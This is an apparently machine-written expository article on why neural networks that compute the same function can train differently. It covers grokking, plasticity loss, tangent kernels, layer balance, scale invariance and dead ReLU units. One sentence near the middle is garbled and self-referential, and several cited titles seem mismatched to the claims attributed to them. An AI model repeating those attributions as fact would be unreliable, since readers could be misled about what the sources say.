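# Neural networks that perform alike now but change differently with further training

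## What it means for two networks to behave alike and train differently

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as a photograph or an equation with a blank, into an output, such as a label or the missing number. The network is made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by an incoming weight, adds up the products and a constant called its bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to the sum. One common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(x, 0), so a positive sum stays unchanged and a negative sum becomes zero. The unit then sends the result to the next layer through its outgoing weights.

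Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs lie from the correct answers on a set of examples. A computer calculates the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight grows, and moves all the weights a short distance the opposite way. With θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which scales the step, one gradient step is

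$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta).$$

In practice each step uses a small batch of examples in place of the whole dataset. Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at every step:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta),$$

where λ sets the strength of the decay. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a λ of 1, decay removes a tenth of a per cent of each weight per step, so a weight that no gradient sustains loses about 63 per cent of its size in a thousand steps. The weight norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights, measures their overall size.

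A network can fit its training data without learning anything that carries over to other examples. Researchers therefore hold back some data, the test or validation set, and say that a network generalizes when it also does well there. Loss and accuracy on these sets measure a network's current outputs, but the next gradient step changes its weights, and many different weights can produce the same accuracy or even identical outputs.

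Grokking is when a network starts to perform well on unseen data long after it has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported it in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with about 400,000 weights on half of the table for division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap round at 97. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on unseen data barely improved until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. For most of that time, the later improvement could not be predicted from training accuracy.

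Plasticity is how well a network can still learn from new data within a fixed amount of training, and plasticity loss is a decline in it caused by earlier training. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues divided ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of two-way tasks such as telling cats from houses. Their networks reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better, and sometimes worse, than a linear network, which has no nonlinear units. The tasks did not get harder, so the networks had become worse at learning. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network performs poorly on old examples after training on new ones. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) describes two forms of plasticity loss,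 in which a network either fails to fit the new training data or fits them but generalizes badly.

Grokking and plasticity loss both raise the question of what, besides present performance, tells us how a network will change with further training. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) conjecture that in both cases a network generalizes poorly while its internal features hardly change, and that in grokking the features eventually start to change again. Other researchers have looked at simpler properties. *FIRE* (2026) lists several suspected indicators of plasticity loss, including dormant units (units with almost no activity), growing weights and a falling effective rank, which means that a layer's activations use fewer independent directions.

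### Same function, same training fit, same score

How much any such property explains depends on how closely the networks under comparison resemble each other to begin with.

By the strictest standard, two networks behave alike if they give the same output on every input, even though their weights differ. For example, if a ReLU unit's incoming weight changes from 2 to 20 and its outgoing weight from 3 to 0.3, its contribution stays the same, since 3·max(2x, 0) equals 0.3·max(20x, 0) for every x. The norm of this pair of weights, however, rises from 3.6 to 20. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states the general rule that multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor, leaves the function unchanged. The factor can be different for each hidden unit. Reordering the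 units within a hidden layer also leaves the function unchanged. Reordering works with any activation, but rescaling fails for smooth activations such as the sigmoid and tanh, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives an example of a ReLU network with one hidden layer that computes the same function as a network with two.

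Two networks have the same training fit when they do equally well on the training data, whatever they do elsewhere. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes exactly how this differs from having the same function in networks with two layers of weights and no activation function. Such a network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂. Every pair of matrices that minimizes the training loss gives the same outputs on the training inputs, but the pairs can disagree in any directions of the input space that those inputs do not cover. Requiring the product W₂W₁ to be as small as possible singles out one function, but infinitely many pairs compute that function. The hidden activity can then take almost any form. One illustration in the paper shows it arranged in the shape of an elephant while the network still solves its task.

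In grokking, the memorizing and generalizing networks both answer nearly all the training equations correctly. On the rest of the table, the memorizing network is close to chance and the generalizing one is close to perfect, so they compute different functions. Two networks with equal training accuracy can also differ in training loss, from which the gradient is computed, because they may get every answer right with different degrees of confidence.

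The loosest standard is the same score: equal accuracy or loss on a test set, possibly with errors on different examples. A score is an average, and it can conceal a good deal. *Sometimes I am a Tree*, which *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) devotes partly to inconsistent training runs, reviews several studies in which

 networks that differed only in their random starting weights or the order of their training examples performed differently on stress tests and on later tasks.

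Most plasticity studies match networks by score alone, if they match them at all. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found no agreed definition of plasticity loss in the literature and proposed their own. They define it as the loss a previously trained network reaches on the latest task minus the loss a freshly initialized network reaches with the same optimizer. This definition doesn't require the two networks to be similar before they train on that task. If the task has unrelated labels, both may start near chance, and their matching scores are then weak evidence that they behave alike.

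### What fixes the path ahead

Four things determine how an ordinary network changes with further training: its weights, the optimizer's stored averages, the data and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and weight decay. Some networks have extra state, such as the running statistics of batch normalization, a technique that rescales activity inside the network.

An optimizer's running averages are easy to overlook, but clearing them can alter later training even when the weights and data stay the same. Plain gradient descent keeps no such averages. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps one of recent gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set each step. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, give the half-life of such an average as log(0.5)/log(β), where β is its decay rate. With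 the values that Power and colleagues used, 0.9 and 0.98, the half-lives are about 7 and 34 steps.

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, show that an optimizer's stored averages can destabilize further training, a cause that comparing only the weights before and after would miss. They trained a small network to memorize random labels for images of handwritten digits, then shuffled the labels and continued training. With Adam's default settings, training soon diverged and most of the ReLU units stopped responding. Once the network had memorized its labels, the gradients were tiny, and so was the stored average of their squares. The new labels produced large gradients, which entered the average of gradients faster than the average of squares, so Adam divided a large number by a much smaller one. Updating the average of squares faster and using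 a larger constant in the denominator prevented the collapse.

The order of the training data can also affect which solution a network reaches. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) describes a test in which two copies of a network train on the same data in different random orders. If the error rises along the straight line between their final weights, the copies have reached separate solutions. When the copies were made at the start of training, the error rose for all but the smallest of the standard image networks in the study.

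A fair test of whether weights shape future learning therefore holds everything else fixed. If two copies receive the same batches in the same order, with the same settings and equivalent optimizer averages, any lasting difference between them must come from the weights. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, came close to this design by copying a network partway through training, slightly perturbing one copy, and training both with identical randomness. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to lead the copies to different solutions, but this sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. The perturbation also slightly changes the network's outputs, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of having different weights that compute the same function. *Design and Analysis of Temporal Representations in Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer to isolating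 this effect. It compares two networks that start with the same function and train on the same batches, but whose gradients act on different parameters, and finds that they diverge at the first step.

An experimenter who rescales a network's weights by hand must also convert the optimizer's averages, which still belong to the old weights, or clear them in both copies. Hardware also adds noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that runs repeat exactly once the experimenter fixes the random seeds for the starting weights, the data order and the data augmentation (random alterations to the training images). *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports exact repetition on ordinary processors, but on graphics processors the weights diverged within 100 steps with everything else held constant. A small gap between two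 runs is therefore hard to interpret without repeated runs to measure the noise.

The same learning rate η can affect two networks differently, because a step of a given length changes large weights proportionally less. The effective learning rate corrects for this. For a network whose outputs do not depend on the overall scale of its weights, it equals η divided by the squared weight norm under gradient descent, and η divided by the weight norm under Adam.

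### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theorists have exact results for simplified networks. The results of Braun and colleagues cover every solution of a two-layer linear network, regardless of the algorithm that found it, but a linear network lacks the units that can become inactive in a ReLU network. Other results concern networks of unlimited width, where the tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how a small training step on one example changes the output on another, can stay fixed throughout training. This regime is called lazy, in contrast to rich training, in which the internal features change.

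Training experiments show what happens under particular conditions, which may be unusual. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that grokking typically appears on small algorithmic datasets and that attempts to observe it in realistic settings had so far failed. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, but Jeffares and van der Schaar attribute such cases to greatly enlarged starting weights. Most work on plasticity has a similar weakness because it switches tasks abruptly, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* finds that plasticity loss is less of a problem when the change is gradual.

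In measurement studies, researchers track a property of the network, such as its weight norm, to see whether it correlates with later learning. A correlation doesn't show which causes the other. Liu and colleagues hold that grokking occurs as the weight norm moves into a range that allows generalization. In a rival account, the network first finds an efficient generalizing solution, and weight decay can then shrink the weights without harming accuracy.

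Intervening on a property and observing the result tests cause more directly, but interventions rarely change only one property. For example, weight decay lowers the weight norm, which raises the effective learning rate, so a benefit from weight decay could come from either change.

Language models are the closest to practical use and the hardest to study with proper controls. Dohare and colleagues estimated that a convincing demonstration of plasticity loss takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as training a single network, and in 2024 they considered a systematic study with large language models impossible for that reason. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) has since studied the problem with natural-language data, and criticizes earlier evaluations for covering only eight tasks, perhaps too few for the loss to appear. Controlled comparisons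 are feasible on smaller models. Kwok and colleagues also ran their perturbation experiment on pretrained language models and found that in some cases more pretraining made later training less stable.

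## Why the same outputs do not fix the next training step

A training step changes a network's outputs only by changing its weights. How much the outputs change depends on how sensitive they are to each weight, and this sensitivity can differ between two networks with identical outputs.

### The tangent kernel

Write f(x) for a network's output on input x, and let the loss be half the squared error, added up over the training examples:

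$$L = \tfrac12 \sum_i \big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)^2.$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of this loss is the error on each example times the gradient of the output on that example. One gradient step therefore moves the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \sum_i \big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i).$$

If the step is small, the output on any input x changes by about ∇f(x)·Δθ, which gives

$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta \sum_i K(x, x_i)\,\big(f(x_i) - y_i\big), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

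K is the tangent kernel. It is the sum, over all weights, of the sensitivity of the output on x to that weight times the sensitivity of the output on x' to the same weight. A step on x' changes the output on x a lot if K(x, x') is large, and not at all if it is zero. With another loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the output replaces the error, and the kernel stays the same.

Networks with the same outputs have the same error but can have different kernels, because the kernel depends on the weights. Reordering the units of a hidden layer leaves the kernel unchanged, since it only reorders the terms of the sum, and the two versions of the network go on training in step. Rescaling a ReLU unit, however, can change how the network trains. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that it changes the relative speeds at which the unit's incoming and outgoing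 weights change direction, and *Path-conditioned training* (2026) notes that networks related by such rescalings generally follow different paths even when the steps are infinitely small.

### An example with two weights

The smallest network that shows this has two weights, a and b, no activation function, and the output abx. Suppose it trains on one example, x = 1 with target 2, so the loss is ½(ab − 2)². The gradient is (ab − 2)b for the weight a and (ab − 2)a for the weight b, and the kernel is a² + b².

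Network A has the weights (1, 1) and network B has the weights (10, 0.1). Both return their input unchanged, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (a, b) | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
| Output at x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tangent kernel, a² + b² | 2 | 100.01 |
| Output after one gradient step, rate 0.01 | 1.0201 | 2.0002 |
| Output after one gradient step, rate 0.03 | 1.0609 | 4.0012 |
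| Output after one Adam step, rate 0.01 | 1.0201 | 1.1011 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, both weights of A rise by 0.01. In B, a rises only from 10 to 10.001, while b doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 because its gradient is proportional to a. B reaches the target in one step, while A covers a fiftieth of the distance. The kernel predicts output changes of 0.02 for A and 1.0001 for B. The true changes are each 0.0001 larger because the step is not infinitely small.

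A large kernel can be a disadvantage. At a learning rate of 0.03, B overshoots to 4.0012 and misses the target by twice its original error. Each small step multiplies the error by roughly 1 − ηK, so B's error shrinks only at learning rates below about 0.02. Near the target, where A's kernel has grown to 4, A's error shrinks at rates below 0.5. So which network learns faster depends on the learning rate as well as the weights.

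Adam narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Its first step moves every weight by the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient, so B goes to (10.01, 0.11). *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) analyses this two-weight network and finds that one Adam step separates the outputs of (1, 1) and (c, 1/c) by η(c + 1/c − 2). For c = 10 and η = 0.01 that is 0.081, the gap in the table. For B to stay equivalent to A, B's a would have to move ten times as far as A's, and its b a tenth as far.

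### What gradient steps conserve and what weight decay erodes

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. Write e for the error ab − 2. Under gradient flow a changes at the rate −eb and b at the rate −ea, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}(a^2 - b^2) = 2a(-eb) - 2b(-ea) = 0.$$

The difference δ = a² − b² never changes, whatever the target. It is 0 for A and 99.99 for B. Since (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4(ab)², the kernel at x = 1 is

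$$K = \sqrt{\delta^2 + 4f^2},$$

where f is the output. The next step thus depends on the output, which a test can measure, and on δ, which no test of the outputs can detect.

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) prove a general result in *Neural Mechanics*. If a continuous change of the weights leaves the loss the same for every dataset, then, under a mild condition, gradient flow conserves a corresponding quantity. Noether's theorem in physics similarly pairs symmetries with conservation laws. For a ReLU unit, the conserved quantity is the squared norm of the incoming weights and bias minus the squared norm of the outgoing weights. For weights that feed into batch normalization, it is their squared norm.

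With weight decay, δ is no longer conserved. Decay of strength λ adds −λa and −λb to the rates of change of a and b, and the same calculation gives dδ/dt = −2λδ, so δ decays exponentially. Suppose B has reached the target and goes on training with η and λ both at 0.01. After about 23,000 steps, δ has fallen from 100 to 1 and the kernel from 100 to about 4.1, while the output has drifted only from 1.9996 to 1.99. If the target then changed from 2 to 3, the next step would close about 4 per cent of the gap, whereas before the decay one step would have closed nearly all of it. The loss curve would barely show this change, because nearly all of it took place along directions that do not change the output. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) argues more generally that weight decay supplies the only restoring force along such directions, and derives the slow timescale of late training from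 this.

Steps of ordinary size also break the law. In the two-weight network without decay, one step multiplies δ by exactly 1 − η²e², which is close to 1 unless the error is large. In B's run at a learning rate of 0.03, the error roughly doubles and changes sign at each step until it reaches about 29 after six steps. By then δ has dropped from 99.99 to about 28, and one more step cuts it to 7. The output then settles at 2, with weights near (2.7, 0.7) and a kernel of about 8. The same network at 0.01 also ends at 2, but with a kernel of about 100. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, saw the same pattern in practical networks when the learning rate was slightly too high. The loss shoots up and then gradually converges, which is known as a catapult.

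### Layer balance, lazy training and rich training

With one weight per layer, δ affects only the speed of learning. When the input has several components, it also affects where learning ends. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solve a network with the output a·(w·x), where w is a vector of first-layer weights and a is a single output weight. The product β = aw fixes the function. Under gradient flow with equal learning rates in both layers, β changes at the rate −M times the gradient of the loss with respect to β, where

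$$M = a^2 I + w w^{\top}.$$

The term a²I lets β move in any direction. The term wwᵀ moves it only along the direction it already has. The conserved quantity δ = a² − ‖w‖² decides which term dominates, and it gives three kinds of training:

- If δ is large and positive, M is close to δ times the identity matrix and hardly changes. The function follows the path that plain linear regression would take. This is lazy training.
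- If δ is zero, M grows and turns along with β, so the kernel changes in both size and direction. This is rich training.
- If δ is large and negative, β first moves only along its starting direction, with a fixed kernel. It turns towards the solution much later, after a delay that grows with |δ|. Training is lazy and then rich.

Kunin and colleagues measure where a run lies on this spectrum with the kernel distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity between the network's tangent kernels at two times. This distance stays near 0 in lazy training and can approach 1 in rich training.

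The balance also determines which solution training reaches when more than one fits the data. For example, three networks with a = 10 and w = (0.1, 0.1), a = 1 and w = (1, 1), and a = 0.1 and w = (10, 10) all start with β = (1, 1), so they agree on every input. After training by gradient flow on the single input (1, 0) with target 2, all three output 2 on that input. On the input (0, 1), which was not in the training data, they output about 1.00, 1.41 and 2.00, respectively. Training changes only a and the first component of w, and the output on (0, 1) is a times the unchanged second component. A network that has to raise a to fit the example therefore changes its output on the other input as well. Kunin and colleagues prove the general rule, a trade-off between reaching the smallest β that fits the data and keeping β's initial direction. When the starting weights are vanishingly small, a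 positive δ and a zero δ lead to the same solution.

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, extend the exact solution to two full weight matrices, with the output W₂W₁x. Their balance condition is

$$W_2^{\top}W_2 - W_1W_1^{\top} = \delta I,$$

and they prove that if it holds at the start of gradient flow, it holds throughout. They break the task into patterns, each a pairing of an input direction with an output direction, and follow how strongly the network has learned each one. When the starting weights already line up with the patterns, as δ goes to zero each pattern follows an S-shaped curve whose speed depends on its own strength s:

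$$\gamma(t) = \frac{e^{2s\eta t} - 1}{e^{2s\eta t} - 1 + s/s_0}.$$

Here γ is the fraction of the remaining distance covered after t steps, and s₀ is the starting strength. The network learns the strong patterns first. As δ goes to plus or minus infinity, the curve becomes

$$\gamma(t) = 1 - e^{-|\delta|\eta t},$$

which no longer contains s, so the network learns all patterns at the same rate.

Balance can also trap a network. Suppose A and B have both learned the target 2, and the target then changes to −2. A has a = b, and because the two weights receive equal gradients, they stay equal. Its output is therefore a², which cannot be negative, so it falls to 0 and stops where both gradients are zero. B only has to move b from 0.2 to −0.2, and one step at a learning rate of 0.01 takes it almost exactly there. Dominé and colleagues prove the same for their matrix networks: a perfectly balanced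 network cannot learn the reversal of its first task, while one with a nonzero δ always can. In their simulations, balanced networks did escape, because rounding errors pushed them off the critical path, but only after an extreme slowdown.

The same study also pretrained linear networks, rebalanced them to different values of δ and fine-tuned them on new data. Fine-tuning worked better and converged faster as δ grew, and worse as δ approached zero. In a transfer experiment, networks first learned a hierarchy of living things, then one new feature of a single item. Networks with a positive δ extended the feature sensibly to related items, and did this better as δ increased, while networks with a negative δ did not. With large output weights, the small input weights still hold the structure of the first task, which the new feature can use.

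In networks with ReLU units, the kernel also depends on which units respond to which inputs, and that can change quickly. Kunin and colleagues show that large output weights paired with small first-layer weights make the first-layer weights change direction quickly, so the pattern of responding units changes while the weights move only a short distance. The imbalance that makes a linear network lazy can thus make a ReLU network richer. They trained ReLU networks on data from a smaller ReLU network, holding the overall scale fixed and varying δ. With a small overall scale and a positive δ, the units lined up with those of the smaller network, and the test loss was the lowest of any setting. With a negative δ, they did not line up at all. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic, shrinking only the embedding's starting weights, which make up under 6 per cent of the total, made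 grokking happen considerably sooner.

The distinction between lazy and rich training also holds in larger networks. Atanasov and colleagues divided the output of fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers by a constant γ, ranging from 0.00001 to 100,000. Small values of γ gave lazy training, even in the transformers, and large values gave rich training. At large γ the loss often stayed flat for a long time before it dropped, but during that time the similarities between examples in the last hidden layer were already coming to match the task. So when the loss is flat, a network's features may be fixed, or they may be changing in a way that will soon produce a sudden improvement.

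### The set of all solutions to one task

The results so far are for networks trained from particular starting weights. To map all the solutions of a two-layer linear network, Braun and colleagues divide the input space into directions the task needs, irrelevant directions that occur in the data, and directions that never occur. In the most general solution, the hidden layer can carry signals from all three, as long as W₂ cancels the irrelevant ones before they reach the output.

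Additional requirements narrow the set. The strictest one is to minimize the total weight norm, ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖². Let USVᵀ be the singular value decomposition of the smallest linear map that fits the data, with the strengths of the task's patterns on the diagonal of S. Then every minimum-norm solution has the form

$$W_1 = R\sqrt{S}\,V^{\top}, \qquad W_2 = U\sqrt{S}\,R^{\top},$$

where R is any rotation or reflection of the hidden layer. These solutions carry nothing from irrelevant or absent directions, and each layer contributes √S. They also satisfy the balance condition with δ = 0. The hidden activity itself is still not unique, because R is free, but the similarity between the activity for any two examples is.

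Braun and colleagues use the map to study representations and noise, not further training. They show that noise in the inputs raises the expected loss by an amount that depends only on the product W₂W₁, so the increase is the same for networks with the same function. Noise in the weights raises the loss by an amount that depends on the size of the hidden activity and of W₂, so the increase can differ greatly between networks with the same function. They found a similar difference between input noise and weight noise in ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units trained on handwritten digits. Rescaling units, duplicating them, or adding units with zero outgoing weights left the function unchanged but made the test error rise faster when they added noise to the weights.

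The tangent kernel connects their map to future training. For a two-layer linear network it is

$$K(x,x') = \big(x^{\top}W_1^{\top}W_1x'\big)\,I + \big(x^{\top}x'\big)\,W_2W_2^{\top}.$$

R cancels out of both terms, so all minimum-norm solutions to a task have the same kernel. Gradient descent keeps these solutions rotated copies of one another, so they respond identically to all later training with the same data. Adam can separate them, because it rescales each weight on its own and a rotation mixes the weights. Solutions that are not minimum-norm can have almost any kernel. The changes to the ReLU networks also alter the kernel. For example, duplicating a unit and halving both copies' outgoing weights doubles the contribution of the unit's outgoing weights to the kernel and halves the contribution of its incoming weights.

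In the two-weight network, the kernel a² + b² is also the squared weight norm. Among networks with ab = 2, the one with the smallest norm, a = b = √2, therefore also has the smallest kernel, 4. Weight decay leads to this network, whose output changes least after a small gradient step.

### Networks that ignore the scale of their weights

Normalization layers reverse this relation between weight norm and speed. Batch normalization rescales a unit's activity to a standard size, so multiplying the incoming weights and bias by a positive constant has no effect on the output. Suppose the same holds for all the weights of a network, so that L(cθ) = L(θ) for every c > 0. Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives c∇L(cθ) = ∇L(θ), and hence

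$$\nabla L(c\theta) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

This is a lemma in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020). Larger weights receive smaller gradients. Now write r for the weight norm and u = θ/r for the weights scaled to norm 1. A gradient step becomes

$$\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta) = r\Big(u - \frac{\eta}{r^2}\,\nabla L(u)\Big).$$

When the scale of the weights does not affect the output, a gradient descent step at learning rate η on weights of norm r has the same effect as a step at η/r², the effective learning rate, on those weights rescaled to norm 1. One factor of r comes from the gradient, which is smaller when the norm is larger. The other arises because a step of a given length turns a longer vector through a smaller angle. Adam largely cancels the size of the gradient, leaving only the second factor, so its effective learning rate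 is η/r.

Suppose the weight norm doubles from 10 to 20 while the outputs stay the same. For gradient descent at η = 0.1, the effective learning rate falls from 0.001 to 0.00025, so restoring the old behaviour would require quadrupling η. For Adam at η = 0.001, it falls from 0.0001 to 0.00005, so η would have to double. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) states that, for gradient descent, multiplying the starting weights by C is equivalent to dividing their learning rate by C².

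Without weight decay, the norm of the weights θ can only grow during training. The loss does not change along the direction of θ, so the gradient is perpendicular to θ, and by Pythagoras's theorem each step adds its squared length to the squared norm. If every step were perpendicular to θ and 1 per cent as long as the starting weights, the norm would double in 30,000 steps. Under gradient flow the norm would stay constant because of scale symmetry, so the growth comes entirely from the finite size of the steps.

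Weight decay pulls the other way. *Robust Training of Neural Networks Using Scale Invariant Architectures* (2022) reports that, under mild assumptions, the norm settles after a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ). The reason fits in two lines. Per step, decay removes about 2ηλr² from the squared norm, and the gradient adds η²G²/r², where G is the size of the gradient at norm 1. The two balance when

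$$\frac{\eta}{r^2} = \frac{\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}}{G}.$$

In the long run, the effective learning rate depends on the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. A network that trains for a long time without weight decay ends up with a much smaller effective learning rate. This is one proposed cause of plasticity loss, and researchers have tested it by resetting weight norms and learning rates.

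The weight norm alone therefore predicts little about the speed of learning. In the two-weight network, doubling both weights multiplies the kernel by 4, although it also changes the output. In a scale-invariant network, doubling all the weights divides the kernel by 4 without changing the output.

Many networks have some layers that normalization makes scale-invariant and others, often the last, that it does not. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024) defines the effective learning rate only for scale-invariant functions. Each scale-invariant group of weights has its own norm and its own effective learning rate, so a single norm for the whole network can hide differences between groups. Lyle and colleagues point out that partially scale-invariant networks also tend to become less sensitive to gradient updates as their weights grow, but this is an observed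 association, and the effective learning rate formula is no longer exact for these networks.

### Beyond linear networks and infinitely small steps

The exact results rest on strong assumptions. Dominé and colleagues require uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, starting weights that satisfy the balance condition, and a hidden layer exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and the output. Kunin and colleagues describe extending their analysis to deep nonlinear networks as their main difficulty, and they leave out the finite steps and random batches of real training, which disturb the conservation laws. *Neural Mechanics* derives equations for how the conserved quantities drift under finite steps, random batches and weight decay, and tests them on VGG-16, a standard image network, trained on a set of small photographs. Those equations cover particular combinations of weights, such as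 the norm of one unit's incoming weights, and do not predict what the network will learn.

The basic effect doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. Kim proves it for transformers, where each attention layer compares "query" and "key" vectors that two separate matrices produce. Doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves every prediction unchanged. But doubling the query matrix also halves its gradient, and an optimizer would have to double that matrix's update to keep the two versions equivalent. Gradient descent halves the update instead, and Adam leaves it about the same. Kim concludes that no standard optimizer preserves the equivalence when both versions use the same learning rate. *Transforming Rank* (2026) gives the correction for a type of residual network, in which layers add their results to a running total. If the layer matrices are multiplied by λ, with a compensating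 change elsewhere, the learning rate must be multiplied by λ² for gradient descent and by λ for Adam, and settings such as weight decay must also be adjusted.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes how Zhao and colleagues (2022) "teleport" a network to other weights with the same loss in order to get a different gradient. Kim instead removes the difference. If an experimenter rescales each such pair of matrices to equal norms and converts the optimizer's averages to match, two equivalent networks become numerically identical and train identically from then on.

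Kim also measured how the imbalance affects later training. In a language model with 123.8 million weights, rescaling the pairs partway through training barely changed the validation loss at the restart. By the end of training, the perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 3.78 ± 0.42 higher than in an unaltered run. With periodic rebalancing, the final perplexity was within 0.02 of that run's. Kim imposed this imbalance by hand, though, and when he left the weights alone, rebalancing made almost no difference. The experiment shows that weights can affect later learning without affecting current predictions, but it gives little reason to think that ordinary pretraining builds up a harmful imbalance of this kind.

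## Why gradient descent cannot revive some units

Gradient descent changes a weight only if the network's output on some training example is sensitive to it. If the output is no longer sensitive to part of the network on any example, the gradient for that part is zero whatever the target, so its weights stay the same. The network's outputs can still look normal when this happens.

### Three networks that output x

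Take inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a network with two ReLU units:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) + v\,\mathrm{relu}(wx + b).$$

Network C has w = 1, b = −0.5 and v = 0. Its second unit responds to inputs above 0.5, but its outgoing weight is zero, so it doesn't affect the network's output. Network D has w = 0, b = −5 and v = 1. Its second unit receives a sum of −5 whatever x is, so it always outputs zero. Both networks output x.

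Now change the target to relu(x) + relu(x − 0.5), which has slope 1 up to 0.5 and slope 2 beyond it. Let e be the output minus the target, and let the loss be half the average of e². The gradients for the second unit are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \langle e\,\mathrm{relu}(wx+b)\rangle, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \langle e\,v\,s\,x\rangle, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \langle e\,v\,s\rangle,$$

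where the angle brackets average over the inputs and s is the slope of the ReLU, 1 for a positive sum and 0 for a negative one. In C, the gradient on v is −1/24. If the other weights stay fixed, a learning rate of 1 brings v within 1 per cent of its target value in about 110 steps. In D, s and relu(wx + b) are zero on every input, so all three gradients are zero, and no other target would change that.

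D's first unit can still learn, but a single ReLU is zero on one side of its bend, so it cannot fit both slopes. Its best fit is about 1.6·relu(x − 0.12), which cuts the mean squared error from 0.042 to 0.0039. The loss can therefore fall by about 90% while half the network does nothing. Weight decay doesn't help either, because it shrinks D's bias towards zero but never makes it positive.

Network E splits the first unit into two identical halves and outputs ½relu(x) + ½relu(x). Both units are active, but because their weights are the same, they receive the same gradients and remain identical, so together they always act as a single ReLU.

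| Network | Second unit | Gradient on the second unit | Lowest mean squared error within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Active above 0.5, outgoing weight 0 | −1/24 on v, 0 on w and b at first | 0 |
| D | Silent on every input | None | 0.0039 |
| E | Copy of the first | Same as the first unit's | 0.0039 |

### Weights that training cannot leave

In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) argue that gradient descent does not undo the known symptoms of plasticity loss because the weights have entered a limited set of settings that training cannot leave.

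They define such a trap as a set of weight settings where, at every point, the gradient of the loss has no component pointing out of the set. Gradient flow that starts in the set stays there. A finite step could still leave a curved set, as a step along a tangent leaves a circle. If the set is flat, like a line or a plane, ordinary gradient descent stays in it too. The paper concentrates on sets that trap the weights regardless of the data, because these remain traps when the task changes.

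Some units are frozen, meaning that the slope of their activation is zero on every input the network receives. Their incoming weights get no gradient from any batch and stay constant, as in D's second unit. A tanh unit with very large incoming weights is nearly frozen. Its output is almost constant at 1 or −1, so its outgoing weight can still learn, but only as a kind of bias.

The theorem assumes, without proving, that the unit stays silent on every input. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) distinguishes an inactive unit, which outputs zero on the whole training set, from a dead one, which becomes inactive and remains so. A unit with w = 1 and b = −5 is silent on inputs from 0 to 1 but would respond to an input of 6. In a deep network, training can also change the unit's inputs by changing earlier layers. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) gives a toy model in which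 an inactive ReLU unit becomes active again, and argues that such units rarely stay dead throughout training.

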